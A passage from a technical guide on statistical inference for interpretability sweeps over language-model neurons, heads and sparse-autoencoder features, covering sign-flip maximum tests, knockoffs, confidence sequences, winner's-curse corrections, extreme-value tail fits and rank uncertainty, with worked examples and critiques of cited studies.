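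Here is the calculation for the first three neurons and three prompts of the invented table of effects in the introduction, with plain means instead of test values to keep the arithmetic short:

| | No flip | Flip prompt 1 | Flip prompt 2 | Flip prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.03 | −0.23 | 0.83 | −0.57 |
| Neuron 2 | −0.20 | 0.27 | −0.33 | −0.13 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.67 | −0.40 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
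| Largest absolute value | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

Three prompts allow eight sign patterns, four of which are mirror images of the other four. Neuron 3 has the largest mean, 0.67, but half of the patterns produce a maximum at least that large, so its p-value is 0.5.

*Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing* (2019) explains why a threshold based on the maximum controls the family-wise error rate. At least one component exceeds a threshold exactly when the largest one does, so a threshold that the chance maximum exceeds 5% of the time produces a false positive in only 5% of sweeps.

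Flipping the signs of whole columns preserves the dependence between components. If an unusual prompt raises 2,000 neurons at once, those neurons still move together in every flipped table. The product of two neurons' effects on a prompt stays the same when both change sign, so their correlation does too. Flipping each neuron separately would remove the correlation and produce the distribution of a maximum over independent neurons.

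In the example sweep the errors are independent, so the maximum test's threshold is 4.56 standard errors, almost the same as Bonferroni's 4.57. But suppose the 10,000 neurons formed 100 groups of 100, with identical errors within each group. The largest chance value would then be the largest of only 100 distinct values, and the threshold would fall to about 3.5. A neuron with a true effect of 0.5 logits would pass 94% of the time instead of 67%. Hemerik cites this ability to adapt to dependence as a major reason to use such methods in multiple testing.

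### Independent and symmetric errors

The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced sign-flipping in 1935 and applied it to Charles Darwin's measurements of 15 pairs of maize plants. The method doesn't require the differences to be normally distributed, but according to Hemerik, they must be independent of each other and symmetric about their mean.

Prompts made from the same template may not be independent. Researchers can account for this by flipping all prompts from one template together. The test then has only as many independent flips as there are templates, so adding prompts to the same 15 templates doesn't add more flips.

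Symmetry matters because the test treats an effect of −0.7 as being as likely as 0.7 under the null hypothesis. An average effect of zero doesn't guarantee symmetry. Suppose a neuron adds 0.1 logits on 99% of prompts and subtracts 9.9 logits on the other 1%. Its average effect is zero, but a sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of missing the rare ones. Every effect in the row would then be 0.1, and the neuron would get the smallest possible p-value.

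*Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (2019) proves that a sign-flip test keeps its error rate at any sample size if the values are symmetric, but only in the limit of many observations if they are skewed. For effects confined to rare prompts, 100 prompts can be far from that limit. An ordinary t-test fails in the same way, so adding more of the rare prompts would help, but switching tests would not.

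The test doesn't work with measures that are never negative, such as KL divergence. Their values can't be symmetric around zero, so nearly every component would pass. Researchers using such a measure could instead test the difference between a component and a random control on the same prompts.

### The smallest attainable p-value

The extra 1 in the formula for $p_j$ counts the unflipped table as one of the possible arrangements. Without it, a component that beat every draw would get a p-value of zero, which overstates what a finite number of draws can establish. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) uses the same formula to test small improvements between models.

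With $B$ random draws, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* used 10,000 draws for its sign-flip tests, so its smallest p-values are all 1/10,001. Each means only that no draw reached the observed value, and the true p-value could be far smaller.

This limit can make it impossible to find anything in a large sweep. If a researcher runs a separate sign-flip test for each of 10,000 neurons, Bonferroni requires a p-value of 0.000005. That takes at least 199,999 draws, and with exactly that many, a neuron passes only if none of the draws reaches its test value. With 9,999 draws, no neuron can pass, however strong its effect. Benjamini-Hochberg also has trouble with 9,999 draws, because at least 20 neurons would have to reach the smallest possible p-value before it reported any. The example sweep would typically have six, five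 real and one by chance.

The maximum test avoids this because the p-values it compares with 0.05 already account for all 10,000 neurons. Nineteen draws are enough in principle, and a few thousand give a stable threshold. *More Power by using Fewer Permutations* (2023) notes that in practice the test's power rises with the number of draws, up to the level reached by using every possible arrangement.

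The number of prompts also limits how small a p-value can be, and more computing doesn't remove this limit. With $n$ prompts there are $2^n$ sign patterns, so a two-sided p-value can't be below $2/2^n$. Separate tests with a Bonferroni correction over 10,000 neurons need at least 19 prompts for a finding to be possible, while the maximum test needs only six. Both need many more prompts for a reasonable chance of a finding.

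Calculating p-values from a normal distribution avoids the draws but requires that distribution to be accurate far into its tail. The normal threshold of 4.57 is too low when each neuron's standard error is estimated from its own prompts. With 100 prompts per neuron, false positives are nearly three times as common as intended. With 20, they are about 43 times as common, or about two per sweep instead of one in every 20 sweeps. Using a t-distribution corrects this if the effects are normal, and raises the threshold for 100 prompts to 4.83.

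Skewed effects are harder to correct for. Suppose a neuron's effects across prompts follow a gamma distribution with a skewness of 1. Even with a known standard error, averages over 100 prompts would exceed the upper Bonferroni threshold about four times as often as they would under a normal distribution. The same skewness would hardly affect a single test at the 5% level.

### A sweep with 1.4 million findings

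Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, removed 4,065 features from layer 5 of Geneformer, one at a time, in 20 cells each, and recorded how each removal changed the activation of every feature in layers 6, 11 and 17. With 4,608 features per layer, that makes about 56 million pairs. Kendiukhov counted a pair as a "significant" edge if Cohen's $d$ was above 0.5 in absolute value and the change had the same sign in more than 70% of the cells. Of these pairs, 1,393,850 (2.5%) passed.

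The rule uses no p-value and does not correct for 56 million comparisons. The number of edges that could be due to chance depends first on how $d$ is defined. Kendiukhov's earlier study, which used the same rule, divides the mean change by what it calls a pooled standard deviation, but the procedure it describes accumulates the variance of the changes themselves, which is a different quantity.

If $s$ is the standard deviation of the changes, then $d$ is the t-statistic divided by $\sqrt{n}$. With 20 cells, the cutoff of 0.5 corresponds to

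$$|t| > 0.5 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 2.24$$

Normally distributed changes with a mean of zero exceed this threshold 3.8% of the time. About 2% of all such changes both exceed it and meet the sign requirement in at least 15 of the 20 cells. Across 56 million pairs, chance alone would produce about 1.1 million edges, compared with the 1.4 million found.

If $s$ is instead the standard deviation of the activations, the rule is far stricter, because a feature's activation usually varies much more between cells than it changes when another feature is removed. For example, if the activations before and after removal have a correlation of 0.9 across cells, the cutoff corresponds to a t-statistic of 5, and chance would produce only about 4,500 edges.

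Inactive features reduce both numbers. The autoencoder allows only 32 active features at each position in the input, which leaves many features inactive in a given cell. If a feature is inactive before and after the removal, its change is zero. A pair can't pass unless its feature changes in at least 15 of the 20 cells. If only a tenth of the pairs meet that condition, the estimate of 1.1 million falls to about 110,000.

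The published counts show that the estimate of 1.1 million is too high. At a rate of 2%, chance alone would produce about 93 edges per layer for each removed feature, but the sweep found an average of 63 in layer 17. Kendiukhov's earlier study is a better check because it applied the same rule to 30 features in layer 5 with 200 cells instead of 20. With 200 cells, the cutoff corresponds to a t-statistic of at least 7, which almost never occurs by chance.

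| Average edges per removed feature | 200 cells, 30 features | 20 cells, 4,065 features |
|---|---|---|
| In layer 6 | 191 | 171 |
| In layer 17 | 62 | 63 |

The edge counts with 20 and 200 cells are almost the same. If most of the edges found with 20 cells were due to chance, the count should have been much lower with 200, so a large share of the 1.4 million edges is probably real. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Kendiukhov chose the 30 features for their clear biological meaning, and they may have more real connections than most features.

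The larger sweep found fewer edges per feature mainly because it measured three later layers instead of twelve. The comparison with the earlier study also divides that study's total of 52,116 edges by 30 features, although the total came from 120. Kendiukhov suggests that using only 20 cells reduced the power to detect small effects and may explain the difference. With a fixed cutoff on $d$, however, fewer cells tend to produce more edges, because a small sample makes $d$ more variable and more pairs with a true value near zero exceed 0.5 by chance.

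The network may well be densely connected overall, but the error rate of the list of edges is unknown. A researcher who wants to rely on particular edges could test them on new cells and apply one of the corrections above to the results.

### Knockoffs for sparse-autoencoder features

Many studies look for features associated with a property of the text instead of intervening on the features. In these studies, a feature can appear important only because it tends to be active together with one that is. Knockoffs address both this problem and the false positives that come from testing thousands of features. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but is constructed without using the labels.

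*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied the method to Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Of the autoencoder's 32,768 features, the study kept the 512 with the highest average activation and created a knockoff for each. It trained a single classifier to predict the labels from all 1,024 features and knockoffs. Each feature's score, $W_j$, is the absolute value of its weight in the classifier minus the absolute value of its knockoff's weight.

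For a feature that adds nothing to the prediction, the original and the copy are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with scores below $-t$ therefore estimates how many of those above $t$ are false positives. The method uses the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

With $q$ set at 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed, so at most 11 features had scores of −0.158 or lower.

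The guarantee holds only if the copies are drawn from the right distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution fitted to the activations. Sparse-autoencoder activations are never negative and often exactly zero, and one of the top three features was active on only 5% of inputs. A normally distributed copy of such a feature can take values the original never takes, so the two aren't interchangeable. The paper says its guarantee doesn't assume normality, which is true only if the copies follow the real distribution. The 10% is therefore an approximation of unknown accuracy.

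The study also overinterprets the features that did not pass. It concludes that about 75% of the 512 features are noise or spurious correlations, though a feature with a real but weak association can also miss the threshold. It describes features with very negative scores as misleading, although chance alone should produce some negative scores, which the method uses to estimate its error. The selected features' scores averaged 5.4 times the absolute scores of the rest, but that ratio would be large in any case because the study used the same scores to select them.

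Even perfect knockoffs would establish only association. The labels describe the reviewer's opinion, not the model's output, so a selected feature helps predict that opinion but may not affect what the model does. Enkhbayar acknowledges this limit.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* found that features strongly associated with a model's answers may have little effect on them. The study ranked features by this association and used Benjamini-Hochberg to choose which to keep. In one example, the model completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the top-ranked of 39 features barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The researchers picked this example after seeing the results, but the broader comparison also supports this finding. When they removed single features, a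 linear probe correctly predicted the direction of the change in 17 to 35% of cases with a nonzero effect, compared with 91 to 97% for gradients.

An intervention sweep measures each component's effect separately, so the maximum test or the corrections in the table apply directly, without artificial copies.

### Intervals that allow for repeated checking

Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity, from July 2026, produces intervals instead of tests. It applies to any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of the gap between a corrupted and a clean run that a patch restores. If the researcher fixes the number of samples $n$ in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of half-width $\varepsilon$ with error probability $\delta$ when

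$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

A 95% confidence interval with a half-width of 0.05 requires 738 samples for one component. To make the intervals for 10,000 components all hold at once with 95% confidence, Asiaee suggests dividing $\delta$ by the number of components, as in Bonferroni's rule. Each component then needs 2,580 samples, only 3.5 times as many, and the whole sweep takes 25.8 million patched runs. Ten times as many components would add only about 460 samples each.

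Hoeffding's bound needs so many samples mainly because it assumes the worst possible variation, in which every score is either 0 or 1. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, a normal interval with the same correction would need only about 84 samples. Hoeffding's bound takes 30 times as many here, but it doesn't require a normal distribution or symmetric errors, which is valuable so far out in the tail.

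For repeated checking, which neither interval allows, Asiaee uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. The simplest version gives the interval after $n$ samples an error probability of

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

These probabilities add up to at most $\delta$ however long the researcher continues. Reaching a half-width of 0.05 then takes about 4,170 samples when testing one component, and about 6,170 per component when testing 10,000.

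A second version uses betting to take advantage of low variation in the scores. For each possible value $m$ of the true average, a hypothetical gambler bets that $m$ is wrong. If $m$ is correct, the gambler can't expect to make money and has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting capital by 20. The interval contains every $m$ for which the gambler hasn't yet reached 20 times the starting capital. When scores vary little, wrong values are excluded quickly.

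Asiaee tested circuits in GPT-2 small for naming the recipient in a sentence. The simple version needed 1,875 samples to establish that a 13-head circuit restored at least 90% of the model's behaviour, while betting needed 102. Across the experiments, betting usually reduced the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 30. The experiments covered a few circuits, not a sweep over thousands of components.

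Confidence sequences could save even more computation in a sweep, because the researcher can stop testing a component as soon as its interval lies well below the effects of interest. Asiaee suggests this but doesn't test it on a sweep. In the example sweep, stopping early would leave most of the computation for the few neurons that might matter.

Asiaee sets negative recovery to zero, which hides components that work against the behaviour and makes noise look like recovery. If the clean and corrupted runs in the example sweep differ by 6 logits, a neuron with no average effect would have an average recovery of about 7%, and one with a true effect of 0.5 logits would have about 12%. With enough samples, even a valid interval for the neuron with no effect would exclude zero. Allowing scores from −1 to 1 removes most of this bias, but it doubles the range and so quadruples the number of samples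 that Hoeffding's bound requires.

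## Estimating and reporting the largest effects

A component reaches the top of a ranking partly because of its true effect and partly because of luck with the prompts, so its measured effect tends to be too large, a bias called the winner's curse. If none of the example sweep's 10,000 neurons had any effect, the largest estimate would still average about 0.39 logits, nearly four standard errors above zero.

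The size of the error depends on whether the researcher wants to estimate the chosen neuron's effect or the largest effect in the network. Suppose the top-ranked neuron has a measured effect of 0.60 logits and a true effect of 0.45, while another neuron has the largest true effect, 0.50. The measurement overstates the chosen neuron's effect by 0.15 and the largest effect by 0.10. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, call the 0.05 difference between the two true effects regret, the loss from choosing the wrong candidate. A researcher who then studies the chosen neuron should correct for the 0.15.

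The overestimate is worse when a sweep has little power. A neuron with a true effect of 0.5 logits passes the Bonferroni threshold of 0.457 about two times in three, and its estimate averages 0.55 when it passes. A neuron with a true effect of 0.3 passes only 6% of the time, and its estimate averages 0.50 when it does. An ordinary 95% confidence interval around an estimate that passes contains the true 0.3 only 57% of the time. Van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved that the relative overestimate always shrinks as power rises.

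### How the largest estimate grows

Let $M$ be the largest of $N$ estimates, in standard errors, when no component has an effect and the errors $z_j$ are normal. For any positive $\lambda$,

$$e^{\lambda E[M]} \le E\big[e^{\lambda M}\big] \le \sum_{j=1}^{N} E\big[e^{\lambda z_j}\big] = N e^{\lambda^2/2}$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because one term of a sum of positive numbers can't exceed the sum. Taking logarithms gives $E[M] \le (\ln N)/\lambda + \lambda/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2 \ln N}$, so

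$$E[M] \le \sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

For 10,000 components the bound is 4.29, and the exact average for independent errors is 3.85. The bound holds however the errors are correlated.

The next table gives the average largest estimate when no component matters, assuming independent errors and the usual standard deviation of 1 logit across prompts. The last two columns show this average as a share of a 6-logit gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

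| Components tried | Largest estimate, 100 prompts | Share of gap, 100 prompts | Share of gap, 10 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 0.16 | 3% | 9% |
| 144 | 0.26 | 4% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.39 | 6% | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 | 8% | 26% |

A claim that the best head recovers 14% of the gap means little without the number of heads and prompts tested. With 10 prompts, the best of 144 heads with no real effect would appear to recover 14% on average. For one head chosen in advance, the same figure would be 2.6 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.009. The number of components tested should include any left out of the paper.

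Adding prompts reduces the largest estimate expected by chance more than testing fewer components does. Cutting a sweep from a million components to 10,000 lowers that estimate by only a fifth, whereas using four times as many prompts halves it.

### When any one of many patches may succeed

A yes-or-no measure has the same problem if one success among many attempts counts as a yes. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas used such a measure in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) to study chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. They gave two models 1,319 school maths problems, asking once for reasoning and once for only the final number. Then they copied the residual stream at one token and layer of the reasoning run into the last position of the number-only prompt and let the model continue. They repeated this for every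 token of the reasoning and about half the layers.

Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with reasoning and 8.7% without. A problem counted as recoverable if at least one patch led to the right answer. By that measure, 99.5% were recoverable for Llama 3.1 8B and 99.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

If each of $m$ independent patches succeeds by chance with probability $p$, at least one succeeds with probability

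$$1 - (1-p)^m$$

If each of 300 independent patches had a 1% chance of succeeding, the probability of at least one success would be 95%. The study made more attempts, roughly 2,400 per problem, judging from the success rates and the about 65,000 patches into Llama that succeeded across 100 problems. With that many attempts, a one-in-800 chance per patch would be enough to reach 95%. However, neighbouring tokens and layers carry similar information, so their patches tend to succeed or fail together. If the 300 patches came in 30 groups of ten, and all the patches in a group always gave the same result, the probability would fall from 95% to 26%.

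Mehrafarin and colleagues also report the success rate of individual patches, which is much more informative. In Llama, the average rate was about 20% in early layers and 30% in later ones. Even when the written reasoning had reached a wrong answer, 8.1% of patches succeeded on the median problem. Rare flukes can't explain rates this high, but the patches might be succeeding because they disrupt the model in general.

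To test that, the researchers replaced each of the 65,000 successful patches with a random vector of the same length. The model still gave the right answer 20.7% of the time. They left out patches that had originally failed, because random vectors might make some of them succeed by chance. But the recoverability measure also counts chance successes, so a fair control has to include the failed patches.

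Even with this restriction, random vectors averaged about 135 successes per problem. If these were spread evenly, random vectors would also recover nearly every problem, but they could instead be concentrated in the few problems the model solves without a patch. The missing comparison is the share of problems that at least one random vector recovers, given as many attempts as the real patches had.

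A patch might also work by getting the model to reason rather than by supplying the solution. Patched runs were right 62.5% of the time when the model wrote out full reasoning and 10.8% of the time when it gave only a short answer.

The study's best evidence comes from patching the same location for every problem. Patching at one combination of layer and relative position, early in the reasoning, recovered 80% of problems when the model could write a long continuation. The researchers chose this location for its success on these problems, but a rate measured on 1,319 problems has a standard error of about one percentage point, so luck in the choice can explain only a small part of the 80%. It is still unclear from this result whether the patch supplied the solution or prompted the model to find it.

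### Extreme-value theory

Extreme-value theory describes the largest values of a sample without requiring the full distribution. If the maximum $M_N$ of $N$ independent draws settles into a stable shape after subtracting a suitable $b_N$ and dividing by a suitable $a_N$, that shape is a generalised extreme-value distribution:

$$P\left(\frac{M_N - b_N}{a_N} \le x\right) \to \exp\left\{-(1+\xi x)^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

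The shape parameter $\xi$ is zero for thin tails such as the normal distribution's, where the right-hand side becomes $\exp(-e^{-x})$. It is positive for power laws, with $\xi = 1/\alpha$ for a tail exponent of $\alpha$, and negative for distributions with an upper limit. For 10,000 standard normal draws, $b_N$ is 3.72 and $a_N$ is 0.25, so the approximate average maximum is $3.72 + 0.577 \times 0.25 = 3.86$, close to the exact 3.85.

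The generalised Pareto distribution uses every value above a threshold $u$, not just the largest. For a statistic $T$ and an excess $y$,

$$P(T - u > y \mid T > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale. *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging* gives simple estimates based on the mean $\bar{y}$ and standard deviation $s$ of the excesses. With the sign of $\xi$ used here, they are

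$$\hat{\xi} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\bar{y}^2}{s^2}\right), \qquad \hat{\sigma} = \frac{\bar{y}}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\bar{y}^2}{s^2}\right)$$

A low threshold includes values from the middle of the distribution, which the formula doesn't fit, while a high one leaves too few values for a reliable estimate.

Knijnenburg, Wessels and colleagues (2009), in *Fewer permutations, more accurate P-values*, use this distribution to estimate p-values too small to obtain by counting random draws. When at least ten draws exceed the observed value, they estimate the p-value by counting those draws. Otherwise, they fit the distribution to the 250 largest draws and test the fit. If the fit is poor, they drop the smallest ten of these draws and try again.

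Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 sign-flip draws for one neuron, and the absolute test values follow a normal distribution. The largest 250 lie above $u = 1.15$, and their excesses have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The formulas give $\hat{\xi} = -0.176$ and $\hat{\sigma} = 0.588$. For an observed test value of 3, the excess is 1.85 and the estimated p-value is

$$0.25 \times \left(1 - \frac{0.176 \times 1.85}{0.588}\right)^{1/0.176} \approx 0.0026$$

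The correct value is 0.0027. For a test value of 4, the estimate is 0.000005, less than a tenth of the correct 0.00006. Because $\hat{\xi}$ is negative, the fitted distribution ends at about 4.5, and anything larger gets a p-value of zero. The five real neurons in the example sweep have an average test value of 5, so most of them would get zero.

Peschel, Boulesteix and colleagues (*permApprox*, 2026) found the same failure in simulations. With 1,000 permutations and 50 observations per group, the 2009 method returned zero for nearly half the p-values. Their version prevents zeros by forcing the fitted distribution to extend beyond the observed value by a margin, and it gave more accurate p-values than the alternatives they tested. But when the observed value is far beyond all the permutation draws, the p-value depends partly on the rule that sets the margin.

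The number of draws the 2009 method saves depends on the tail. Knijnenburg and colleagues measured how many draws gave a reasonably accurate estimate:

| True p-value | Counting, normal | Pareto fit, normal | Pareto fit, Cauchy (very heavy tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9,000 | 4,100 | 840 |
| 0.0001 | 36,000 | 23,000 | 1,100 |
| 0.00001 | 260,000 | 62,000 | 1,300 |
| 0.000001 | over 1,000,000 | 560,000 | 1,500 |

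Test values in a sweep are usually closer to a normal distribution than to a Cauchy distribution. Bonferroni requires a p-value of 0.000005 for 10,000 neurons. Even the Pareto fit would take between 62,000 and 560,000 draws per neuron to reach that, so the maximum test still takes far less compute.

### What a fitted tail cannot predict

Hydrologists fit these distributions to past floods to estimate how large a rarer flood might be. A complete sweep leaves no unmeasured components to extrapolate to. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so once a researcher has measured them all, an estimate of the largest effect among 1,440 heads would describe a hypothetical larger network.

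Extrapolation would make more sense if a researcher had tested a random sample of components, but it can still miss a few outliers. A random tenth of the example sweep has a 59% chance of containing none of the five real neurons. The sample would then contain only noise, and the researcher could not learn by fitting its tail that neurons with an effect of 0.5 exist elsewhere.

A tail fitted to measured effects also mixes the distributions of true effects and sampling error. In the example sweep, about 245 of the 250 largest estimates come from neurons with no effect, so the fit would mostly describe sampling error. Using more prompts shrinks the error and changes the fitted scale, although the network stays the same. The distribution of true effects can have a very different shape. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 components raises the largest normally distributed error by only 19%, but raises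 the largest true effect 4.6-fold if true effects follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5.

These methods are more useful for reference distributions and for the effects of one component across prompts, because in both cases a researcher can always draw more samples.

### Remedies for the winner's curse

Suppose the top neuron in the example sweep has a measured effect of 0.62 logits, about average for the largest of the five, and the runner-up has a measured effect of 0.55. Both have a true effect of 0.5. The table compares ways of estimating the top neuron's effect.

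| Method | Result for the top neuron | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.62, interval 0.42 to 0.82 | None, but biased |
| 100 fresh prompts | 0.50 on average, plus or minus 0.20 | 100 more patched runs |
| Empirical Bayes, distribution known | 0.50 | No runs, but needs the shape of the tail |
| Interval conditional on winning | 0.08 to 0.81 | No runs, but can be extremely wide |
| Simultaneous interval | 0.16 to 1.08 | No runs, but 2.3 times as wide |

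Retesting on new prompts is the simplest remedy, because luck on the old prompts doesn't carry over. Retesting five neurons on 100 new prompts takes 500 patched runs, compared with a million for the original sweep. With 1,600 new prompts, the standard error falls to 0.025 and the retest takes 8,000 runs, still under 1% of the sweep. The researcher should report only the new estimate, since averaging it with the old one brings back half the bias. Huang's study of GPT-2 small, which re-estimated the top five heads on held-out prompts, took about 200 seconds in total on a computer without a GPU.

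If new prompts are unavailable, the existing ones can be split, but this greatly reduces statistical power. Choosing neurons on 50 of the 100 prompts cuts the average number of neurons with real effects that pass Bonferroni from 3.3 to 0.8. Cross-fitting chooses a neuron on each half, estimates its effect on the other half, and averages the two estimates. But the halves would pick the same top neuron at most about a fifth of the time, so the average often wouldn't describe any particular neuron. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, no method was best for every purpose, but cross-fitting worked best when candidates were similar and the uncorrected estimate when they differed greatly.

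Empirical Bayes methods use the whole sweep to decide how far to shrink each estimate. In *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), the statistician Bradley Efron examined a formula that Robbins had first reported in 1956. Let $\mu$ be a component's true effect in standard errors, $g$ the distribution of true effects, $\phi$ the standard normal density and $p(z)$ the density of all the measured effects. Then

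$$p(z) = \int \phi(z-\mu)\,g(\mu)\,d\mu$$

Differentiating gives $p'(z) = p(z)\,(E[\mu \mid z] - z)$, which rearranges to

$$E[\mu \mid z] = z + \frac{d}{dz}\ln p(z)$$

The correction uses only the density of the measured effects, not that of the true effects. If this density were known exactly for the example sweep, the correction would shrink an estimate of 0.62 to 0.50, one of 0.40 to 0.24 and one of 0.35 to 0.03.

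The researcher must estimate the slope of the density in the tail, which contains only a handful of neurons. Assuming that the true effects follow a bell curve would shrink the largest estimates far too much. Nearly all the variation in the example sweep is noise, so that assumption would shrink every estimate by about 99%, reducing 0.62 to 0.008.

*Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* (Forde, Hemani and Ferguson, 2023) compares corrections for genetic studies, which test about a million variants at once. One version of empirical Bayes stabilises the tail by making the logarithm of the density linear beyond the tenth largest value. The five real neurons would usually all lie beyond that point, so the correction would subtract the same amount from each.

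Another method they tested adjusts the p-values for the false discovery rate and converts them back into effects. It works best when many effects are real, so in the example sweep it would cut a third-ranked estimate of 0.50 to about 0.31. Forde and colleagues' own method simulates new estimates around the measured ones and uses the change in ranking to estimate the bias. It performed well in their comparison, but it is unclear whether it would do so with five real effects among 10,000.

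Methods based on conditional likelihood did poorly in the same comparison. They estimate $\mu$ from the probability of the observed value given that it passed a cutoff $c$:

$$L(\mu) = \frac{\phi(z-\mu)}{\Phi(\mu-c) + \Phi(-\mu-c)}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the Bonferroni cutoff, the most likely true effect is 0.61 for an estimate of 0.62, 0.30 for an estimate of 0.50, and only 0.05 for an estimate of 0.47. All three estimates could easily come from neurons with a true effect of 0.5. The method ignores the rest of the sweep, so it can't use the fact that the other strong neurons also measure around 0.5.

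An interval can also be computed conditional on a neuron being the winner, meaning the one with the largest estimate. If the errors are independent and normal, the winner's estimate then follows a normal distribution cut off below at the runner-up's estimate, so the interval depends heavily on the gap between the two. If the runner-up's estimate were 0.61 instead of 0.55, the interval would run from −3.1 to 0.73, even though a larger runner-up estimate is no evidence that the winner's true effect is small. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) cites a proof that such intervals have infinite expected length.

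*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) describes a conditional test for the component with the smallest p-value. At the 5% level, the test rejects roughly when that p-value is less than 5% of the second smallest. This is about as strict as correcting for the number of components when only one matters, but if five matter equally, the test can fail to reject for the top component even though the evidence for each is strong.

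*Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) describes a hybrid method that falls back on simultaneous intervals when the signal is weak. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026), Bakshi, Gao and colleagues instead add randomness to the selection and account for it in the estimate. Randomised selection generally gives more precise results, but the chosen component may not be the one with the largest estimate.

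Simultaneous intervals are wide enough to contain the true effects of all 10,000 neurons at once 95% of the time, so they remain valid for any neuron, however the researcher picked it. With a Bonferroni correction, each interval extends 4.57 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. Narrowing the intervals to the ordinary width would take 5.4 times as many prompts.

Zrnic and Fithian's zoom correction narrows the winner's interval by ignoring candidates too far behind to have plausibly won. With 100 prompts, it would hardly help in the example sweep, because the five real neurons lead by only five standard errors, which is too little among 10,000 candidates. With 1,600 prompts, they lead by 20 standard errors, and the correction only has to account for those five. The interval would then extend about 2.6 standard errors, or 0.064 logits, on each side of the estimate,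 compared with 0.114 logits for Bonferroni.

Fresh prompts are the best choice for most sweeps. They take little compute, require no assumption about the distribution of effects, and work even when errors are correlated across components. Simultaneous intervals are a good alternative when the prompts come from a fixed dataset.

### Uncertainty in ranks

Ranks are often less certain than effects. In the example sweep, the five largest positive estimates belong to the five neurons with real effects only about half the time. Those five neurons have equal true effects, so their order is due to chance.

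A researcher who reports the top five components after seeing the ranking needs simultaneous confidence sets, which cover the true ranks of all the components together. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) points out that marginal sets don't support this kind of selection, because each is suitable only for an item chosen in advance. *csranks* (2024), which describes an R package for ranking, gives examples of both from OECD countries' results in the 2018 PISA maths test for school pupils. The United Kingdom's 95% marginal set runs from rank 7 to 23, and Germany's simultaneous set runs from 7 to 24.

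A confidence set for a neuron's rank can be built by comparing the neuron with every other one. If errors are independent, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of 0.14 logits. After a Bonferroni correction for 9,999 comparisons, one neuron must lead another by 0.65 to rank reliably above it. The neuron at 0.62 therefore ranks reliably above only those that measured below −0.03, and its rank could be anything from 1 to about 6,000. This method is conservative, but simultaneous sets for all 10,000 ranks would be even wider. There can thus be strong evidence that a neuron's effect is above zero, as there is here, but almost no information about its rank.

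With 1,600 prompts, the required lead falls to 0.16, and the set of ranks for each of the five real neurons shrinks to 1 through 5. More prompts can't narrow it further because the five are tied. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) treats tied items as sharing a set of ranks, because a tiny change in their true values could put them in any order. The correct answer for each of these neurons is therefore "one of the top five."

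Real sweeps use the same prompts for every component, so the researcher should calculate the difference between two components on each prompt and take the standard error from those differences. If an odd prompt raises both components' measured effects, the shared error cancels. The standard error of the difference can then be much smaller than one calculated from the two separate standard errors.

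### Plots that show every component

A bar chart of the top ten components doesn't show how far they stand out from the rest. A histogram of all the components does, but its tail can be hard to see unless the vertical axis is logarithmic. In the example sweep, with bars 0.02 logits wide, the tallest bar would contain about 800 neurons, so a bar for a single strong neuron would be nearly invisible on a linear axis.

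A quantile plot compares the estimates with chance by sorting them and plotting each against the value expected at that position if no component had an effect. Most of the 10,000 neurons would lie near the diagonal, but the largest estimate would be 0.62, compared with 0.39 expected by chance. If the whole line is steeper than the diagonal, either many components have small effects or the standard errors are too low.

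Plotting each component's effect on one half of the prompts against its effect on the other half shows the winner's curse. Components whose effects were large on the first half only by chance have effects closer to zero on the second, while real effects stay near the diagonal. Huang used a similar plot, with one point for each of the 144 heads, to compare the correct and faulty ablation code.

For a few hundred heads, one chart can show every estimate in order with its simultaneous interval. For a million features, the researcher can plot the thousand largest estimates individually and the rest as a histogram, and give the total number tested in the caption.

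## Recovery fractions measured on few prompts

Researchers often report a patching effect as a recovery fraction, the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs that the patch restores. For an output measure $L$, it is

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

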